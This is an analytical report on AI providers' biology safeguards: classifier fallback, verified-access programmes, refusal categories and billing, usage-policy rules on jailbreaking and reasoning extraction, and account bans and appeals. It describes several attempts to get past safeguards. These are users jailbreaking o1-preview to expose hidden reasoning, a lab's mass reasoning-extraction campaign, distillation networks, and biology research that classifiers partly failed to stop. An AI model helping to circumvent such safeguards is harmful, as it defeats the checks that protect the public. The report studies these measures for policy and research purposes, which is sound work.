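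When a request triggers fallback, the researcher loses the ability that made the stronger model worth choosing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a protein-design test in which Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. A protein designer with ordinary access to Opus 5.5 may not get that performance, because molecular design is one of the areas that trigger fallback.

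Fallback can also affect the rest of a conversation. Claude's apps show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it, but they leave the weaker model selected. The researcher can switch back, though the old request may trigger the classifier again because it is still in the conversation. Editing that request often helps. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do next.

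Developers who use Claude through its API have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, their software simply receives the refusal. They can let Anthropic choose the replacement model or list up to three models in order. If a replacement is overloaded, the software still receives the refusal, so Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect.

This creates a problem for research that depends on consistent methods. Suppose a laboratory asks Opus 5.5 to assess 500 protein variants and 60 of the requests fall back to Opus 5. A difference between the assessments of two variants might then reflect a difference between the models. The API response includes the name of the model that answered, so the laboratory should save it with each result. It could also disable fallback and treat the 60 refusals as missing data, or run all 500 requests on Opus 5.

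### Why reasoning extraction has no recommended fallback

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 blocks attempts to extract its reasoning instead of passing them to another model, probably because switching models wouldn't remove the problem. Opus 5 can give a less dangerous answer to a virology question, but its own reasoning is also protected, and revealing it could help someone train a copy.

Honest users also need a fallback less with reasoning-extraction safeguards, because they can usually reword a request and get a useful answer from the stronger model. But a virologist usually can't remove the dual-use part of a question without changing the question itself.

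Anthropic seems to have reached this position gradually. Axios reported in June that Fable 5 passed distillation requests to Opus 4.8, along with biology and cybersecurity requests.

### Verified access

Verified access is the only one of these responses that gives the vaccine researcher a full answer while refusing the attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer it to life scientists.

| Programme | Who can apply | What it provides |
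|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations doing legitimate life sciences research | Anthropic's most capable models, for internal research and development |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a biology research purpose that fits their mission | OpenAI's mainline models |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | An older specialised biology model, for everyday scientific work |
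| GPT-Rosalind Research | The same organisations, after a more demanding review | Newer and less restricted biology models |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT and Codex, without API access |

Anthropic developed its biology access programme with the US government, according to its model launch post, *Made with Fable 5.1*. Access was by invitation at first, as IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* reports, but life scientists can now apply. Verified organisations can use Mythos 5.2, which lacks much of Fable 5.2's biology blocking.

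These organisations still have safeguards, but lighter ones. Arab48's *أنثروبيك" تنقل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى "التجارب البيولوجيّة* (2026), an Arabic news report, describes them as adjusted to suit drug discovery, biological research, clinical development and manufacturing. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

That could be a serious obstacle for a drug company with unpublished compounds. Anthropic plans to offer automated monitoring of prompts and answers that stay in the customer's own storage, so it would not need to keep copies. Until then, eligible cybersecurity customers who already have a no-retention agreement can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2, but the exception does not cover life scientists.

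OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, as a preview in April. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, as announced in an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

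OpenAI's application form for the mainline models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires applicants to prove who they are, where they work and that they have authority to apply. They also describe their research, and approval covers only the activities they describe. These can include vaccine development, public health work, data analysis and science teaching under an institution's supervision.

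The form also addresses the risk of an attacker inside an approved organisation. It asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it considers this necessary, without a refund.

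These conditions are reasonable because OpenAI has less protection once it relaxes its own filters. OpenAI still depends on the organisation to notice when a trusted employee asks questions unrelated to their project. A provider could look for this too by comparing each user's requests with the approved research, but an ordinary change of research direction would also look suspicious.

OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes what changes when selected institutions are approved for access. OpenAI's models may give these institutions more detail in dual-use areas but still block content associated with weapons or other acute risks. The usage policy still applies, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

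GPT-Rosalind applies the same idea through two access tiers. Discovery covers tasks such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments, while Research is for frontier biological work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that Discovery users get an older model, are monitored more strictly and need another review to move up to Research. Approval for either tier covers only internal work by authorised staff, so a biotechnology company cannot build GPT-Rosalind into a product for its own customers.

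### What mistaken flags cost biologists

Complaints began as soon as Fable 5 came out. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that it would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists one user's request that Anthropic allow Fable 5 for laboratory-management systems that do no research. Such software might contain pathogen names simply because it tracks samples.

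These reports show that the classifiers interfered with some ordinary work, but not how often they interrupted biologists. The figure in The Executive Brief's headline appears to cover sessions of every kind, so it does not give the rate for biologists.

Biologists also cannot easily tell from Anthropic's published improvements how often their requests will be diverted. Anthropic reported reductions in diverted biology requests of about 85% in August and 40% with Fable 5.2. If both figures measure the same thing, the classifier now diverts about 9 requests for every 100 it diverted at first. A laboratory that originally had half its questions diverted would now have 4.5% diverted, and one that originally had 5% diverted would now have 0.45% diverted. Without the starting rate, a biologist cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

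It is also unclear who benefited most. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the 85% as a reduction in false positives on benign medical queries. If the improvement was mostly in medical questions, it would have helped patients and doctors much more than virologists, whose questions Anthropic still intends to divert.

A test of scientific research by AI agents gives a rough idea of how much safeguards reduce performance outside the most sensitive fields. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A loss of 0.7 percentage points is small, but the test covers more than biology, and a much larger loss in virology would be hard to see in the average.

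Mistaken flags cost users money too. Anthropic charges for biology refusals, as it does for reasoning-extraction ones, and charges separately for the fallback answer. At Opus 5.5's price, a researcher who attaches 100,000 tokens of papers pays about 40 cents for the refusal alone. Anthropic says it charges for refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and cites the low volume of false positives in this category as justification. But the volume could be low because few customers are biologists. Refunding verified organisations would spare many of the people affected without making attacks cheaper.

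Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the decision to launch with a very broad classifier. It argues that this let Anthropic release the model while it worked on a more precise classifier, and that waiting would have delayed the benefits for everyone. This is a good argument for most users, who rarely ask about virology. But the decision hurt biologists most, and Anthropic did not announce its verification programme until September, three months after the launch.

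Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters that the company is "always balancing" faster drug development against the risks (*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, 2026). OpenAI has been more direct about the drawbacks of its standard safeguards, acknowledging that they "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work.

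### Researchers without an institution

Both companies verify organisations, which leaves independent researchers with no obvious way to qualify, although being harder to check does not make them more dangerous. A retired virologist may know more about influenza than anyone at an approved start-up, but has no institutional mission for OpenAI to compare with the research. Very small companies may have trouble for the same reason, since a three-person laboratory has few ways to separate duties or appoint someone to watch for insider threats.

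Students depend on their supervisors for access under the Rosalind Academic Plan, because the principal investigator or another designated leader applies for the laboratory. Approval does not cover the rest of the university, and a student cannot get access by buying a subscription. Students at universities outside the United States cannot use the academic plan and would need their university to obtain access under an Enterprise or Business agreement.

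Location has been a greater barrier at Anthropic. eWeek reported that only certain vetted US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic planned to widen access. Export controls had made its predecessor, Mythos 5, temporarily unavailable, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government approved. A laboratory that builds its work around a restricted model could therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. An institution cannot apply at all if the provider does not serve its country.

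Other schemes make access cheaper. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 scientists around the world a year of free or discounted Claude subscriptions. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers to pay for GPT-Rosalind access for trusted developers who build tools for work such as outbreak detection and pandemic preparedness. But biologists with cheaper subscriptions still face the standard classifiers, and the biodefence scheme covers only a small part of biology.

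An approved university could sponsor independent researchers by giving them a formal position and supervising their work, but it has little reason to do so under OpenAI's terms. Most customers must cover third-party claims that arise when someone uses their access in breach of the rules, so the university would take on legal and financial risk for someone it barely knows. Unless a provider verifies individuals itself or shares that risk, an independent vaccine researcher who uses Opus 5.5 will keep getting answers from Opus 5.

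## Deciding which rule an attempt breaks

A virologist whose question falls back to Opus 5 has usually not broken any rule. Anthropic tells users in its *Usage Policy* that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Before a provider acts against someone, it has to determine separately what that person did wrong, if anything.

People easily confuse a classifier's category with a breach of the usage policy, a breach of contract or a breach of the law. A classifier's category is an automated guess about a piece of text. The usage policy is about conduct, so whether someone has broken it depends partly on their purpose and permissions, and the provider decides. A contract can also forbid things that would harm only the provider's business, such as using its model to build a rival product. The law applies to people whatever they have agreed to, and courts decide what it means.

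Someone who commits a crime with a model has probably also broken the provider's usage policy and contract. Anthropic forbids illegal uses in its usage policy, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users, requires them to follow OpenAI's usage policies. But a customer can break a contract without breaking any law. A block doesn't show that the user broke any of these rules, because a classifier can flag an innocent request.

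A provider can also act for reasons unrelated to what someone asked. Anthropic's (2026) transparency report for late 2025 lists the usage policy, the consumer or commercial terms, and the rules on supported countries as separate grounds for enforcement. OpenAI can suspend an individual's account if their use could cause risk or harm, even if they have broken no rule, so a suspension doesn't prove a breach either.

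### Anthropic's refusal categories

When a classifier on a recent Claude model declines a request, the response usually includes a category. Claude Fable 5 launched in June with three categories, according to the developer guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). Anthropic now lists five and leaves the category empty when none fits.

The table matches each category to the closest rule. Anthropic itself connects "frontier_llm" and "general_harms" to their rules. The other matches are inferences from the wording of Anthropic's rules.

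| Category | What the request might do | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | Usage policy: no exploiting systems "without authorization of the system owner" |
| "bio" | Enable biological harm | Usage policy: no work on biological weapons, or on making agents more dangerous |
| "frontier_llm" | Help develop competing AI models | Commercial terms: no using Claude "to build a competing product or service" |
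| "reasoning_extraction" | Make the model reproduce its reasoning in the answer | None by name; the closest are bans on bypassing "guardrails" and on reverse engineering |
| "general_harms" | Fall under another part of the usage policy | Usage policy: depends on the request |
| None | Fit no named category | Unknown |

The current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas also quotes the clause on competing products from Anthropic's commercial terms, and Anthropic uses the same words in its terms for schools. Anthropic's consumer terms, which ConductAtlas dates to 8 October 2025, include a similar ban.

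A "cyber" block is weak evidence that the user broke the policy. Anthropic allows security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but a classifier often cannot determine whether either is true. For example, a request to find weaknesses in a login page looks the same whether the user owns the website or wants to break into it.

The policy behind the "bio" category is harder to apply to the vaccine researcher who asks how influenza could escape existing antibodies. Besides banning work on biological weapons, Anthropic forbids using Claude to modify, design or test a biological agent to optimise its resistance to "medical countermeasures", which would include vaccines. The clause is under a heading about weapons, so Anthropic probably doesn't mean it to cover vaccine research. But it has no exception for defensive work, and a researcher who designs escape variants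 to test a vaccine does roughly what it describes.

Verified access may not fully resolve this. Anthropic describes its verification programmes as a way to get "adjusted safeguards", which is different from permission to do something the policy forbids. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, participants may have to accept additional terms, which could make the exception explicit. Until a researcher has that exception in writing, the best argument is that the ban on weapons work was never meant to cover vaccines.

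The classifier for "frontier_llm" checks the subject of the request, while the contract concerns the customer's purpose. A student who builds a small language model for a course might trigger the classifier without competing with anyone. A company copying Claude might ask only mathematics questions, which would break the contract without triggering this classifier.

The usage policy is broader than the commercial clause because it forbids people to "use outputs to train an AI model" without Anthropic's permission, even if the model doesn't compete with Claude. A company that asks Claude to label 50,000 emails and trains a spam filter on the labels could break this rule. Customers can train models through Anthropic's own fine-tuning services, where available, but only for their use of those services.

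"Reasoning_extraction" has the weakest connection to any written rule. Anthropic bans "intentionally" bypassing guardrails, and someone who doesn't know that a guardrail exists can hardly intend to bypass it. In June, Bricken and colleagues described the category as covering requests that "attempt to extract" Claude's summarised thinking, which suggests a purpose. Anthropic now describes it as covering requests for the model to reproduce its reasoning, and an old template can contain such a request without anyone intending to extract anything.

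The explanation that comes with a refusal can imply that the user broke a rule. The June guide's sample message for a cyber refusal referred to "violative cyber content" and said that Anthropic had blocked the request under its usage policy. The current sample says that the request "could enable cyber harm". The newer wording is better because it describes a risk without accusing the user of anything. However, Anthropic warns developers that the wording may change, so the difference may not reflect a deliberate decision.

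A charge for a refusal also doesn't imply that the user broke a rule. Anthropic charges for refusals in the "frontier_llm", biology and reasoning-extraction categories, and the charge depends on the category, not on a finding that the user broke a rule. A developer whose application serves the public should not close a customer's account just because one of these categories appears in a log.

### OpenAI's and Google's rules

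OpenAI divides its rules between a usage policy for everyone and separate contracts for individuals and businesses. Its *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, and its terms for individuals on 1 January.

| Subject | Usage policies | Terms for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past safeguards | No "circumventing our safeguards" | No bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" |
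| Extraction | No attempts to "extract protected reasoning" by forbidden means | No "automatically or programmatically" extracting data or output |
| Competing models | No training "alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's models | No using output to develop models that "compete with OpenAI" |
| Biological weapons | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | No "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity" |

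The weapons rule expressly covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. The same wording appeared in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025. The rule is narrower than Anthropic's because it does not separately ban changes to a biological agent's properties, so the vaccine researcher is less likely to break it by accident.

Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's names reasoning extraction. The policy forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning through "unauthorized access, reverse engineering, or circumvention of safeguards". A failed jailbreak would break this rule, because it covers attempts. A user who asks to see the reasoning probably wouldn't break it, since an open request is not obviously any of those three methods.

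OpenAI's terms for individuals ban automatic extraction whatever the purpose, so someone who runs a script to save their own ChatGPT answers could breach them without trying to copy the model. API customers need automatic access, so they have a different contract. The 2025 version of that contract forbids businesses to use output to develop competing models, but allows for "a Permitted Exception". According to ConductAtlas, a new version took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI's latest usage policies still recognise these exceptions.

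The usage policies now describe forbidden training in much more detail than either contract. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to create training tasks for a substitute model, grade its answers or select its training data. A contractor who uses these models to grade the answers of a client's rival chatbot can break the rule even if the client does all the training. The rule also applies when a company collects answers for a permitted evaluation and later uses them as training data, so a breach can occur months after the last request.

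OpenAI describes these changes in *We're updating our Usage Policies* as a clarification of existing restrictions. That is plausible for training directly on answers but less obvious for grading, because before November a contractor could have argued that grading a model's answers did not count as using output to develop a model. The previous policy applied until 20 November, so the provider should judge earlier conduct by that version and the contract then in force.

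OpenAI's ban on training is still narrower than Anthropic's. It covers models intended to replace OpenAI's models or services, so the company with the spam filter could probably use ChatGPT's labels. Google's terms for Gemini developers similarly forbid customers to use the service to develop models that "compete with the Services". A company that uses all three providers could therefore need Anthropic's permission for training that the other two allow.

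### The o1-preview warnings

In September 2024, OpenAI treated a flag as proof of a violation in warnings it sent to users. Soon after it released o1-preview, some users who had asked about the model's reasoning reported receiving emails from the company. According to Landymore, OpenAI wrote in these emails that it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards".

PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* quotes more of the message. OpenAI told recipients to stop and to make sure they were following its terms of use and usage policies. It added that they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", its internal name for o1, for "additional violations of this policy". In this passage, OpenAI threatened to remove access to the new model, not to the whole ChatGPT account.

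The users had done very different things. 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* reports that Marco Figueroa of Mozilla received an email after trying jailbreaks. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, received a policy warning in the chat after telling the model not to reveal anything about its "reasoning trace". PC Gamer took his case as strong evidence that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context. One message isn't enough to establish that, but it suggests the system could flag someone for asking the model to keep its reasoning hidden.

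OpenAI had said publicly, in a passage that Willison quotes, that it hid the reasoning because it did not want to show users "an unaligned chain of thought". This doesn't explain why asking about the trace would count as getting round a safeguard. None of these reports includes an explanation from OpenAI of what triggered the warnings.

The wording of the emails implied more than a flag could establish. "Attempting" implies that the user meant to get past a safeguard, and "additional violations" implies that they had already broken a rule. Both implications may have been fair to Figueroa, since a jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to defeat safeguards, but they were unfair to Goodside if he described his message accurately.

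A better warning would have identified the message, stated that an automated system had flagged it, and named the rule that might apply. It could also have shown the user how to ask for an ordinary explanation. These details would have helped curious users see what to change without helping a determined attacker much.

### Six cases

The cases in the table show how the same safeguards can catch very different conduct. Unless otherwise noted, the person in each case has no special permission from the provider.

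| Case | Rule most likely broken | Intent and repetition | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious user asks to see all the reasoning | Probably none | The user isn't trying to defeat a safeguard | Whether an open request can ever count as circumvention |
| A developer's template includes a reasoning field | Probably none at first | One template can cause thousands of flags without any bad intent | When continued use starts to look deliberate |
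| A user keeps rewording a request after blocks | Bans on getting past safeguards | Repetition suggests intent if each version seeks the same blocked content | How many attempts are too many |
| A company collects answers in bulk for training | Bans on training with outputs or building competing models | Purpose decides the matter, and volume is only evidence of it | Which models compete, and whether the company has permission |
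| A vaccine researcher asks a dual-use question | Probably none | A research purpose matters, but the provider may be unable to check it | Whether Anthropic's clause on modifying agents covers defensive work |
| Someone seeks instructions for a biological weapon | Weapons bans, and possibly criminal law | A single attempt can be serious | What the person intended, and whether asking is itself a crime |

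Rewording is not suspicious in itself, because Anthropic recommends it for prompts that trigger "reasoning_extraction". It matters more whether the new request asks for something different. The online shop's request does, because it replaces the reasoning field with a short explanation, but someone who asks for the full trace forty times, disguising the request differently each time, is still trying to get it.

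In the template case, the developer can easily miss the refusals at first. If the template is still running a month after Anthropic explained the problem to the developer, carelessness becomes a less convincing explanation. Even then, the developer may only be slow to update an old program, so before alleging extraction, Anthropic should look for signs that someone is saving the reasoning.

A company that collects a model's outputs in bulk may break several rules without ever triggering a block. Its purpose is hard to prove from the requests alone, because a company that sends a million coding tasks might be training a rival model or testing its own software.

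A provider may therefore find it easier to prove that a copier broke its rules on accounts. Anthropic forbids people from reselling access without permission or creating multiple accounts to avoid detection. Since November, OpenAI has required platforms to get approval before giving other people direct access to its models. These rules help only if the copier uses such methods, and breaking them doesn't prove that anyone trained a model.

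Intent can also be uncertain when someone asks about weapons. A novelist with no plan to hurt anyone might ask for more detail than any story needs. The provider should still refuse, but it needs more evidence to conclude that the novelist was developing a weapon than it needs to refuse the request.

If the novelist then uses a jailbreak to get the material, the provider no longer has to settle that question, because bypassing the safeguard breaks both companies' rules whatever the reason. Many countries' criminal laws also prohibit developing biological weapons, but whether a question to a chatbot amounts to an attempt depends on the country and on what else the person has done.

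### When safety testing is authorised

Safety researchers often jailbreak models deliberately, so the rules on getting past safeguards apply to them most directly. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" alongside circumventing safeguards. Both policies require researchers to get permission before starting, even if their intentions are good.

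Researchers can get permission through a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report weaknesses under agreed rules. Testers searched for universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's biology classifiers through such a programme. The permission covers only what the rules allow, so approval to test the biology classifiers would not automatically include attempts to extract reasoning.

A bug bounty run by another company does not give researchers the right to attack the model. For example, if a bank invites researchers to look for weaknesses in its website, Anthropic allows them to use Claude for this work as long as they follow the bank's rules and the law. If Claude's cyber classifier blocks a request, the bank's permission does not entitle them to jailbreak Claude, but they can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards.

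OpenAI can grant researchers exceptions to its usage policies case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards around it. Each exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. A university approved to study how well a model refuses biology questions would therefore need further approval before using the answers to train a competing model.

OpenAI also permits research and "model evaluation and benchmarking" within the limits of its rules on training, but it is less clear how much safety research this covers. Under the current policy, a researcher could describe a project like Li and colleagues' test of reasoning models as benchmarking, while OpenAI could call it unsolicited safety testing if nobody had asked permission. A published definition of safety testing would help researchers, especially academics with no contact at the company.

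Coordinated disclosure means telling a company about a weakness privately and giving it time to fix the problem before publishing. The researchers who found the weakness in encrypted reasoning alerted the providers this way. This reduces the risk to other people, but a later report does not count as permission for the original test under either company's usage policy. Researchers who follow this process may therefore still have to admit to a breach in their report.

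Some AI researchers have proposed a legal safe harbour, in which providers would promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on reporting weaknesses and protecting users. This could protect testers from contract claims and the loss of their accounts. It would not bind a prosecutor or another company whose data the test exposed, so full protection would also need changes to the law.

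The main objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. A provider can partly answer it by setting conditions that someone copying a model would find hard to meet, such as a limit on the number of traces collected and a deadline for reporting them. A researcher can demonstrate a leak of protected reasoning with a few harmless mathematics problems, so the provider loses little if it forgives a test it didn't approve.

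Tests of biological safeguards need stricter conditions because a successful test can produce dangerous instructions. The researcher then has a copy, and deleting it or reporting it promptly doesn't guarantee that nobody else has seen it. A provider can therefore reasonably require advance approval, agreed questions and secure storage for the answers. A provider that does so has more responsibility to answer applications quickly, including those from researchers without a well-known institution behind them.

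## Sanctioning accounts and hearing appeals

Most people who trigger a safeguard get only a refusal, but the provider can go much further if it decides that someone has broken a rule. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings, suspension and termination as possible sanctions. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies* (2026) quotes a clause from the version updated in March that allows OpenAI to disable a user's access and report them to law enforcement.

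The table lists the possible consequences from mildest to most severe.

| Consequence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | Automatic | Automatic |
| Charge for the refusal | Automatic in three categories | Not documented |
| Warning | Among its listed sanctions | Emails to o1-preview users in 2024 |
| Loss of one model | Automatic but temporary, through fallback | Threatened in the 2024 emails |
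| Suspension | Among its listed sanctions | Possible under its terms for individuals |
| Termination | Among its listed sanctions | Bans on fraudulent accounts |
| Referral to authorities | Shared findings from a biology case | Possible under the March policy |

Warnings and bans depend on a finding about the user's conduct, but Anthropic does not say how often a person makes that finding.

### Charging for refusals

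When a classifier refuses a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic charges for the input if the category is biology, competing AI models or reasoning extraction. It doesn't charge if the category is cybersecurity or general harms, or if the refusal has no category. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the part of the answer already sent, whatever the category. Even free refusals count towards the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much they can send in a given time.

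As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for refusals in the three categories where it measured few false positives, and says the list may change. Cybersecurity refusals are presumably free because the classifiers for that category make more mistakes. Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 and 5.1 for security work to expect "high fallback rates", so charging for those refusals would penalise a lot of legitimate work.

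The charge for requests that Anthropic refuses on biology grounds is small. If a customer sent 10,000 such requests of 2,000 tokens each to Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens, they would pay $80 for the 20 million tokens. On Fable 5.2, which costs twice as much, they would pay $160. They would pay nothing if the classifier had put the same requests in the cybersecurity category.

A company that wants to copy a model can easily afford $80 to find out what works. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes one AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests to test ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. At the same length and price, those requests would have cost the lab less than $100 even if Anthropic had refused nearly all of them.

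Charging for refused requests adds most to the cost of large extraction campaigns, and only when the safeguards already stop most attempts. If one attempt in 500 succeeds, each reasoning trace costs about $4 in refused requests, and 100,000 traces cost about $400,000. If refusals were free, the copier would pay only for successful attempts. The charge hardly deters someone who wants a single dangerous answer about biology, because 500 refused attempts cost only about $4.

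It also assumes that the person sending the requests pays the bill. Anthropic says copying campaigns often use stolen payment cards and API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. In those cases, the bill goes to the victim of the theft.

Honest customers pay for false positives too, because Anthropic's billing rules include no refund for them. If the online shop's old template triggers the reasoning-extraction classifier on 10,000 refund requests over a weekend, the shop pays $80 and has none of them sorted by Monday. Mistakes tend to cluster like this on particular templates and fields of research. If they were spread evenly, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends a million requests of this length would pay about $8 for mistaken refusals, out of an input bill of $8,000. For most of the customers affected, the lost work probably matters more than the money.

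### When one member of an organisation offends

A business account may cover hundreds of people, so a provider that finds misuse by one of them has to decide whether to sanction that person or the whole organisation.

In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer that appears to work in agriculture complains that Anthropic banned its organisation without giving a reason. The writer wonders whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites led to the ban. The ban covered the administrators' email addresses, so they could no longer see the company's usage or bills. They tried several ways of reaching Anthropic but had received no reply when they wrote.

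This is the customer's side of a dispute, and the customer may have left out or not known about something serious. But the practical problem is plausible. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, argues that suspending a business may affect its model access, account control, billing and appeals separately. A company could be unable to use Claude or to manage the account it pays through.

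The GPT-5 system card describes a more selective approach for OpenAI's API. Developers can label each request with a "safety identifier", a code that distinguishes one end user from another. If a user repeatedly requests harmful biological information, OpenAI can withhold answers to that user until its monitors have checked them. It may eventually ban the user, while the developer's other customers keep their access. OpenAI recommends the identifier to developers whose traffic contains such requests, and may revoke their access to the model if they refuse to use it.

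This seems fairer than banning the developer, but it works only if the developer assigns the codes honestly. A fraudulent reseller could give one user a hundred codes. The codes also let OpenAI link one person's requests over time, which some users would rather avoid.

Providers ban groups of accounts when they believe the accounts belong to one operation. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news article, OpenAI removes whole networks of accounts involved in copying its models. Anthropic's September report describes nine accounts it linked to a group writing software for a military drone swarm. Eight had done only ordinary freelance work, but Anthropic says it banned the accounts associated with the group. A group ban makes sense if the same people control all nine accounts, since they could otherwise move the military work to another account. Banning a large company's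 accounts as a group is much harder to defend, because most employees have no connection with the person who broke the rules.

### The number of bans

OpenAI takes action each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in campaigns to copy its models, according to OKDIARIO. 新智元 reports that the ban rate rose noticeably in the summer of 2026. The range is wide, since 5,000 accounts a week would total 260,000 a year and 50,000 a week would total 2.6 million. "Action" may include measures short of a ban, since OpenAI banned some accounts and restricted others after the July extraction campaign.

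The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation by 12 October. This total has no starting date, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's weekly range.

Few of Anthropic's bans are for distillation. The company banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons in the first half of 2026, and tens of thousands of distillation bans would be less than 1% of that. Anthropic averaged about 63,000 bans a day. Spending one minute on each would take about 130 people working eight-hour days, so software probably makes most of these decisions.

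None of these figures is a count of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that when Anthropic bans one account in a copying network, a new account takes its place. A rise in bans could therefore mean the provider is catching more people, or the same people are opening accounts faster.

### What successful appeals reveal

Anthropic has published four sets of half-yearly totals. The first is in its *Platform Security* (2025) and the second in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the second half of 2025, and the July edition covers the first half of 2026. The last two columns are calculated from these totals.

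| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the number of appeals. This figure can't be used as the error rate for all bans, because fewer than 4% of banned accounts led to an appeal. People with many disposable accounts have little reason to contest a ban, which would make the error rate higher among appealed bans than among all bans. But some innocent users also don't appeal, because they give up or never learn that they can.

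Very different error rates could produce about 1,700 successful appeals. If only 1,700 of the 1.45 million bans were mistaken and every affected user appealed successfully, the error rate would be about 0.12%. If 14,500 were mistaken and only 12% of those users appealed successfully, there would be 1,740 successful appeals, but the error rate would be 1%.

Anthropic also judges the appeals itself. It may reject a valid appeal, or restore an account after a real violation because the user has promised to stop. Some appeals decided in one period will concern bans from the previous one. An outside reviewer could estimate the error rate much better by examining a random sample of all bans, including uncontested ones.

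Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold, an increase that still needs explaining. Anthropic may have introduced a less accurate detection system, wrongly banned one large batch of accounts, or become more willing to admit mistakes. Any of these could produce similar totals. The totals also cover every kind of violation, from child abuse to use in unsupported countries, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate for biology or reasoning extraction.

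### The 2026 biology bans

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said it knew of no private company that had published this kind of evidence before.

| Research | What the classifiers did | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests | Bans in May; findings shared with other AI labs and authorities |
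| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to its weakest models | Ban |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | Did not block the work | Ban |
| Venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Mostly did not interfere | Ban in May for use from an unsupported region |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Mostly did not interfere | Ban in May for use from an unsupported region |

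The chikungunya case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, which could help vaccine developers or make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude.

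In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic thinks Claude's help was mainly clerical, such as data analysis and study design, because the classifiers kept the researcher away from stronger models. The poxvirus case is more worrying in this respect. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, and the classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

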